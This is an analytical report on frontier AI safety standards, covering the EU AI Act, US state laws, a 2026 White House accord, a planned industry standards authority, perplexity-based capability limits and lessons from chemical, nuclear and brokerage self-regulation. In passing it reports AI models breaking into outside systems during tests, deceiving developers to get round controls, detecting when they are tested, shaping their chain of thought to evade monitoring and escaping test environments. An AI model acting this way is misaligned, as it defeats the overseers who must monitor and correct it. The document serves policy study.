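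Half of the eight existing standards carry no penalty, but they can still matter to a court or a journalist if somebody can use them to show that a particular company fell short. To allow this, a standard must state clearly what the company has to do and by when, and outsiders need a way to check whether the company has done it.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first shared promises at the White House in July 2023. They agreed, among other things, to let outsiders help test their models before release, to invest in protecting model weights, and to publish reports on new models more powerful than those of the time. Critics can check whether a company published a report, but the promise to invest in security is almost impossible to break because any spending arguably keeps it. The government treated the commitments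 as a stopgap until legislation passed. Three years later, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still listed voluntary commitments to the White House among the building blocks of an American system.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more ambitious. According to Open Philanthropy, 16 companies signed them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next international summit, in February 2025, and to state in it which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds, with no exception for when competitors were less careful.

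Outsiders could easily tell whether a company had published a framework by February 2025, but they could hardly ever show that it had crossed a threshold, because the company itself set the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results.

### What Europe can demand

The EU was the first to give a regulator power specifically over frontier models. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce such risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

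The act states these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a more detailed Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act, while one that doesn't sign has to show this another way. Most leading Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is still subject to the act, so it can't claim that no standard applies.

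The code is most specific about reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health or property. Anthropic had found three break-ins by 24 July 2026. If they counted as serious breaches, it had until 29 July to tell the Commission's AI Office. The code fixes the number of days, though a lawyer could dispute whether a break-in that its victims never noticed was serious, or whether the act covered this kind of research.

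The code's central duty is much less exact. A signatory must keep systemic risks "acceptable", and it largely decides for itself what that means. But it must justify its judgement in a report to the AI Office when it releases the model, and the office can disagree.

Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. These powers probably help more than the wording of the requirements in proving that a developer has fallen short. The Commission can ask for test results, which a critic cannot learn from a published framework alone. The maximum fine rises with a developer's turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

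### Three American states

Congress has passed no equivalent law, so the binding American rules come from the states. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027, a year after California's SB 53. The Paypers reports that large developers must register with New York by 1 January. A new office called DIGIT will oversee them, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their safety frameworks.

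The state laws clearly require large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites, so anyone can show that a developer is breaking the law if its framework is missing. The deadlines for reporting incidents are just as clear. A developer must report to New York within three days of discovering a reportable incident, and to California within 15 days.

The standards are less clear about which incidents developers must report. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or an injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

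Anthropic's break-ins almost certainly fall outside all four, because its models hurt nobody and used a connection that somebody had left open. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might fit the fourth, but OpenAI could argue that its models exploited a software flaw without deceiving anyone. This may be one reason Bonta's lawsuit over the attack relies on older laws.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, creates another gap. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, many far less, according to figures that Kaplan disclosed in December and the Chinese technology site IT之家 published in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, and still need a safety framework, if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the act might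 not require it to publish a transparency report for most of its releases, even though some are among the most capable models in the world. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many more of them.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that legislators were assuming bigger pretraining runs would produce the most capable systems, just as developers were turning to other methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that the same amount of computing improves a model more at some stages than at others, and that training a model to reason probably gives an especially high return. A developer can therefore comply with a compute threshold that no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones.

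It is harder to check whether a developer follows its framework than whether it published one. SB 53 makes breaking the framework a violation, but violations still have to be detected. Illinois's law should make that easier, because large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained when the governor signed the law in July 2026. An auditor could ask to see the record of a check that the framework promised, which someone reading the framework online cannot do, but could not fault a company for promising too little.

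The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of a year's sales. A finding that the company broke the law may cost it more than the fine, because victims can use the finding in their own lawsuits.

Some developers want Congress to build on these laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which proposes a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The blueprint appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end the confusion over how it would regulate frontier models, but kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller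 developers. Secret rules may influence the companies that have seen them, but nobody else can use them to show that one of those companies fell short.

### The White House Accord

The White House published its next agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

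Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
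3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This arrangement resembles how banks manage risk, with each layer checking the one before it. Under such an arrangement, a second team at OpenAI assigned to follow up on warnings might have stopped the tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

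The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them either way.

Several people at the White House that day did not sign. According to Hindustan Times, they included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop AI models, had signed the 2023 commitments. No Chinese developer signed the accord, so it covers most frontier AI development in the United States but not the whole industry.

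Near the start of the accord, the signatories write that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted by the news agency IANS. None of the four layers depends on what competitors do, unlike the strongest promises in Anthropic's policy. A signatory that answers criticism by saying that its rivals do the same is therefore contradicting what it signed. OpenAI came close to doing this in its reply to California's lawsuit in November. The accord came after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI did not breach it in July, but a critic can fairly remind the company that Brockman signed it.

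Companies that oppose joint limits can also accept the same sentence. If each company is responsible only for its own technology, nobody is responsible for how fast the companies compete, so Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown earlier that month, could sign without changing his mind.

It would be hard to prove that a signatory had broken the accord. The fourth layer is the easiest to test, since it only requires checking whether the board has an independent committee for this purpose. But the accord sets no deadline, so a company without a committee can reply that it is still setting one up. The accord also does not define who counts as independent or require companies to publish the auditor's findings.

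A break-in by a company's model would not prove that the company had breached the standard either. IANS and Hindustan Times both describe the duty as having controls against unintended hacking. If that is right, a company could meet the duty and still have a control fail. Critics would need to see the controls, and only the company, its auditor and its board are sure to see them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal duty, although the Federal Trade Commission might treat falsely claiming to follow it as deceptive. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

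### A regulator without a government

Somebody has to write the accord's details, and three of its signatories were already planning a body that could do so. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because good technical staff and large-scale testing are expensive, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The organisation could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds and runs to write rules for its own members.

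The Information reported in *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the talks a few days later. By the end of the month the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it by law, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of that business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

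The three companies first wanted federal oversight too. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, and that the companies decided to go ahead without the government. Without government backing, the authority would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. If no law requires developers to join, a developer that dislikes a rule can leave and keep selling its models, and one that never joins loses only the members' good opinion.

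The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Certification would fill one gap in the accord, because a company could no longer choose just any evaluator and call it independent. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the authority would set practical benchmarks for the three companies' existing public safety commitments. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to secure a model "appropriately", but a benchmark could specify which attacks the security must withstand.

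The companies were also considering whether the authority should test models itself. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already does some of this, but people in the industry worry that it lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex systems. The industry has an older body of its own, the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes technical reports on how developers assess dangerous capabilities. In one method it describes, novices act out the steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help, and developers compare how often they succeed. Such reports can make good practice easier to copy, but they are not binding.

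According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hoped in late September to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. They had not said what enforcement powers it would have. The plan already had opponents, including the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel". The authority has yet to publish a standard, so no company can have violated one. Two months later, OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI but did not name the authority or any other body to check them.

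### Limits on how capable AI may become

Most of the standards so far concern how a developer tests, reports and supervises its models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman propose a standard for how capable the models may be. They argue that society should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, and raise the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman worry that even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control.

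Another of their reasons concerns competitors. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, and that it paused work on its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". A shared limit would address both complaints if each developer could see that the others were keeping to it.

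They prefer to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over all the tokens is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Lower values of either mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2.

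OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on a test set drawn from its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. That uncertainty is his main argument for the measure. Tests for particular dangers can find only those that somebody thought of, whereas a falling loss is a warning that something new may be coming.

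Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not exceed it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the systems that monitor a model's chain of thought.

The proposal is not yet a standard that anyone could break. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. He also presented the discussion of perplexity as a way to further the accord, whose signatories had promised to write standards together.

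Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thanked OpenAI for its openness and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight and considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it is a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection is that reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家 gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with a score from an index that combines many capability tests.

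| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

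Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure. He cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. For instance, a developer might train its model on less of the kind of text the test uses, so that the model looks weaker than it is.

A limit on pretraining alone could also make AI more dangerous by pushing developers towards more reinforcement learning. If the training tasks reward the wrong thing, a model can learn to maximize its score or behave in other ways its developer did not want. In recent Anthropic tests, models with more pretraining behaved slightly better. An automated measure of misalignment fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that the result is hard to interpret because the better models are also more likely to detect that they are being tested.

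Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another of Anthropic's points, that developers held back by a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. They might then move well past the limit as soon as it was raised.

These objections would defeat a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted to use other measurements as well. He admitted that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. The disagreement is about how much the limit should depend on loss.

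Loss has one advantage as a standard: it is a number. If developers agreed on a test and a limit, a developer whose model went past the limit could not claim to have interpreted the rule differently. Agreeing on the test is hard, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 800 tokens with an average loss of 0.95. The first looks better per token, but its total loss is 800 and the second's is 760, so the second predicted the file better. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem. Developers would also need a test set that none of them had trained on, and an outsider to run the test, since no company will want to be judged on a rival's private code.

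Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. He concedes that monitoring is getting harder. More capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the contents of its chain of thought when asked to. But he thinks developers can still catch misconduct such as escaping a test environment if they strengthen their monitoring models as the models being monitored become more capable.

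A waiting period is the easiest of these to turn into a rule, because an auditor inside the company can check it by comparing two dates. Tests of whether a model can evade monitoring measure the danger more directly than loss does, but nobody has yet proposed a score at which a developer would have to stop.

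## Do shared standards change what companies do?

Most standards for frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but other industries have much longer records. Chemical companies, nuclear plant operators and stockbrokers in the United States have each set up a body to police their own members, with very different results.

### A code without inspectors

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and by 1990 only 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes of practice that every member had to adopt.

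*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by King and Lenox, tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. There were reasons to doubt that it had. The codes listed more than 100 things a company should do but set no targets it had to meet. Members had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but chose how much and where, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

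King and Lenox used government records of the toxic chemicals that 3,606 plants released between 1987 and 1996. Adding up the pounds would have been misleading, since a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They therefore divided the amount of each chemical by the smallest accidental spill that a plant has to report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a typical plant of the same size and type would have released that year. A plant's score was

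actual emissions − expected emissions,

so a plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers.

The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than their peers on average, and afterwards they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. The second finding is weaker because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. However, few companies joined or left in those years, which made an effect hard to detect with this test. None of their tests showed members improving faster. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme may have done nothing to cause.

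King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection. After an accident, a member could cite the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. This is the same defence as saying that competitors do the same, except that the company can also point to its membership.

The programme does seem to have protected its members' reputations, even if the air near their plants was no cleaner. An accident at one chemical company harms the others too, because outsiders cannot easily tell careful companies from careless ones. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after Responsible Care began.

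Membership may also have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated effect was less than a quarter as large. A voluntary code may work better where a company gains by following it. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

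By 2002 the association was telling critics that it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside auditor. The lack of this requirement had been the programme's most obvious weakness, but two studies of the years 1996 to 2010 found no measurable benefit from adding it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers emissions from 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a small improvement. An auditor who checks only that a company has a system for setting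 targets will pass one with low targets, and auditors of AI safety frameworks could easily have the same problem.

### Grades behind closed doors

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had realised that an accident at one plant would affect all of them. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

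The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO's methods after the 2010 disaster, to see whether oil companies should have something similar. At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. About a third were permanent staff. The rest were on loan from the industry, so they knew the work and could take home what they learned. INPO also matched the industry's salaries, which government inspectorates often cannot do. (It now monitors plants' data between visits as well, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).)

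INPO graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. A plant with a good grade paid less for insurance, and a company that left INPO risked losing its cover from the industry's mutual insurer.

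INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees sleeping on the job, and they found the owner's replies unsatisfactory. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, INPO and a panel it had convened criticised the company so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

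American plants became safer. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's head told the oil spill commission that the average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none, and that workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused. Every utility belonged to it, so nobody could make the comparison between members and outsiders that King and Lenox made. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve safety, since a reactor that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity, and a typical reactor's output rose from 63% to 91% of the maximum. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes accused INPO of inspecting plants too leniently and has asked whether a body that the industry pays for can be impartial.

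People also disagree about why INPO works. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits private peer review and the involvement of chief executives, rather than penalties or federal authority. King and Lenox give more weight to the regulator in the background and to the way regulation had reduced competition between utilities. Peach Bottom supports their view, because INPO's complaints alone had not fixed the plant. Keeping the grades private probably made executives more willing to accept them, but it meant that people living near a plant could not find out that it had received a 4.

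### The brokers' record

FINRA, the brokers' organisation that AI developers have taken as their model, is much more open about its results than the chemical association and has far greater powers. Its *News Releases & Statements* report a $20 million fine for UBS's American brokerage over money-laundering controls, and the expulsion of a firm whose cofounders FINRA also barred.

FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, while its total sanctions rose from $87 million to $154 million, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). The larger total does not show that FINRA became stricter. Fines would have fallen by 15% without a single $26 million fine against the trading company Robinhood, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

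Figures like these cannot show whether brokers behave well, since a fall in cases could mean fewer offences or less effort to find them. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) offers a better measure, the share of financial advisers with a record of misconduct. It was 7% overall and more than 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of these advisers were repeat offenders. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did were rehired within a year, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

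So FINRA punishes offenders without always keeping them away from customers. Nobody knows how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA. The researchers could measure the problem because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records. INPO doesn't publish its grades, so nobody outside the industry could study them in the same way.

### What the stronger bodies have

| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
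|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | None from outside until certification in 2005 | Teams from INPO and other utilities, every two years | FINRA's own examiners |
| Penalties | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance | Fines, expulsion, bans |
| Regulator behind it | None enforcing the codes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Securities and Exchange Commission |
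| Shared fate after an accident | Reputation | Reputation and the industry's future | Weaker |
| Results | No measured benefit for emissions, possibly fewer accidents | Large improvements, cause uncertain | Many penalties, many repeat offenders |

INPO has all four features, so its success cannot show which matters most. The chemical industry is more informative, because certification came later than the rest of the programme and seems to have changed little by itself. A shared fate was not enough either. Bhopal gave chemical companies a strong reason to protect their common reputation, but a trade association can do that by improving the industry's image without changing its practices. Brokers have less to fear from one another's scandals, and their compliance depends mostly on the law.

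The National Commission also describes how, in 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices.

### Who kept the White House promises?

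Nobody was responsible for checking whether AI companies kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

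OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored nothing. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and the best met two of the three criteria.)

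A zero meant only that a company had published no adequate evidence, and some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe. High scores can also mislead, since fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either.

A larger difficulty is that the scores describe what companies did after signing, and some would have done the same things without signing. The leading developers may already have been more careful than the others before the White House asked them to sign. King and Lenox could follow members and non-members for a decade because the law required large plants to report their emissions every year, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

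### Late frameworks and late reports

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, since safety frameworks were due by February 2025. A month after that deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, compared with 20 signatories, and xAI's was only a draft. Still, just three of the 12 had a framework before the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the deadline. That timing is fairly good evidence that a voluntary promise can change what companies do, at least when the promise is to publish a document by a certain date. Mistral in France and Z.ai in China still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

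Promises without a deadline have worked less well. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a safety report and called the release experimental. About three weeks later it published a short model card, but critics thought the card revealed very little about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

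Calling a release experimental is a weak excuse, because the label doesn't change the harm a model can do. But the Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results, so although the parliamentarians could show that Google had been slow, they would have had difficulty showing that it had broken a rule.

Grok 4 had a similar history. After researchers at rival companies criticized xAI, it published a model card in August 2025, about six weeks after the launch. The criticism may have helped, but it did not make xAI a careful company. By the summer of 2026, the institute's reviewers could find no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. California's law now sets when companies must publish such documents for new frontier models.

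### A C+ at best

The Future of Life Institute published its newest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

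The scoring is open to several objections. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the reviewers agreed. Four companies did not answer the survey, which may partly explain why three of them failed. These scoring choices could easily change the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

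eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades also do not certify how safely a model performs in use. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with many outside testers. Later that month it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which the danger came from how it ran its tests.

The index is more useful for following changes over time. Five developers, including xAI, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, but four of the five had also weakened their pledges to pause. They could do both because the laws require frameworks but leave much of their content to the developer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable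 replacement. Mistral's last place does not show that Europe's stricter rules are ineffective, because the reviewers stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce them.

### Would an AI authority work better?

The standards authority that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning would start with fewer advantages than INPO or FINRA. In July 2026, the industry and the White House still seemed likely to agree on a FINRA-style body under federal supervision. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* called the form reasonable but listed important unsettled questions.

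Outside evaluators see a frontier model only when its developer agrees, usually one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. An industry authority without guaranteed access could inspect only what its members chose to show it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI see more, but each company chose to let them in.

Even with full access, inspectors would have trouble deciding on a grade. INPO compares about a hundred reactors built to a few designs, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns that AI has no settled science of assessment, that models become too capable for the tests, and that a certificate means little once a developer has changed the model. Good testers are also scarce, and most work for the AI companies. INPO solved a similar problem by borrowing staff and paying industry salaries, and an AI authority could do the same.

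But borrowed staff and industry money would raise doubts about independence. The council's experts compare developers that pay for their own evaluations to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would accept only outside money for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". INPO's history suggests that an industry-funded body can still be effective, but a federal regulator also monitored the plants with its own inspectors.

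It is unclear whether an accident at one AI developer would harm the others, as an accident at one nuclear utility would. A customer who loses confidence in one developer can move to another the same day, so an accident may even help that developer's rivals. Regulators investigating the break-ins of 2026 have concentrated on two developers, not the whole industry. But those break-ins also prompted new federal guidance for all developers, and a much worse accident could lead to restrictions on all of them.

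The authority's founders have not said how it would punish a member. Under Demis Hassabis's July proposal, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to complete it before deploying a model in the United States. That would be a stronger sanction than any INPO has, but it would need the government's backing, which the planned authority lacks.

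## May competitors agree on safety standards, and whom do they favour?

Members of a standards authority without the government's backing also risk breaking competition law (antitrust law, in American terms), because they are competitors agreeing on how to run their businesses. The risk exists even if they agree only to be more careful. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, which American courts read as a ban on unreasonable restraints. The law is based on the assumption that customers do better when rivals compete. If five developers agree to release their next models six months late, customers wait six months longer for a better product, and none of the five can win them over by releasing sooner.

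The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts have two main ways of judging such agreements. Some, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means that a court will not consider arguments about their benefits. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They usually apply the rule of reason to safety standards and the *per se* rule to agreements to produce less, so the outcome depends heavily on which kind of agreement the court thinks it is judging.

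### Safe bridges and plastic pipes

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence. Justice Stevens wrote that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is unreasonable. He added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The Court did not need to decide whether price competition led to worse engineering, because that argument was for Congress to consider.

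This is awkward for AI developers, whose main reason for slowing down together is that competition makes them careless.

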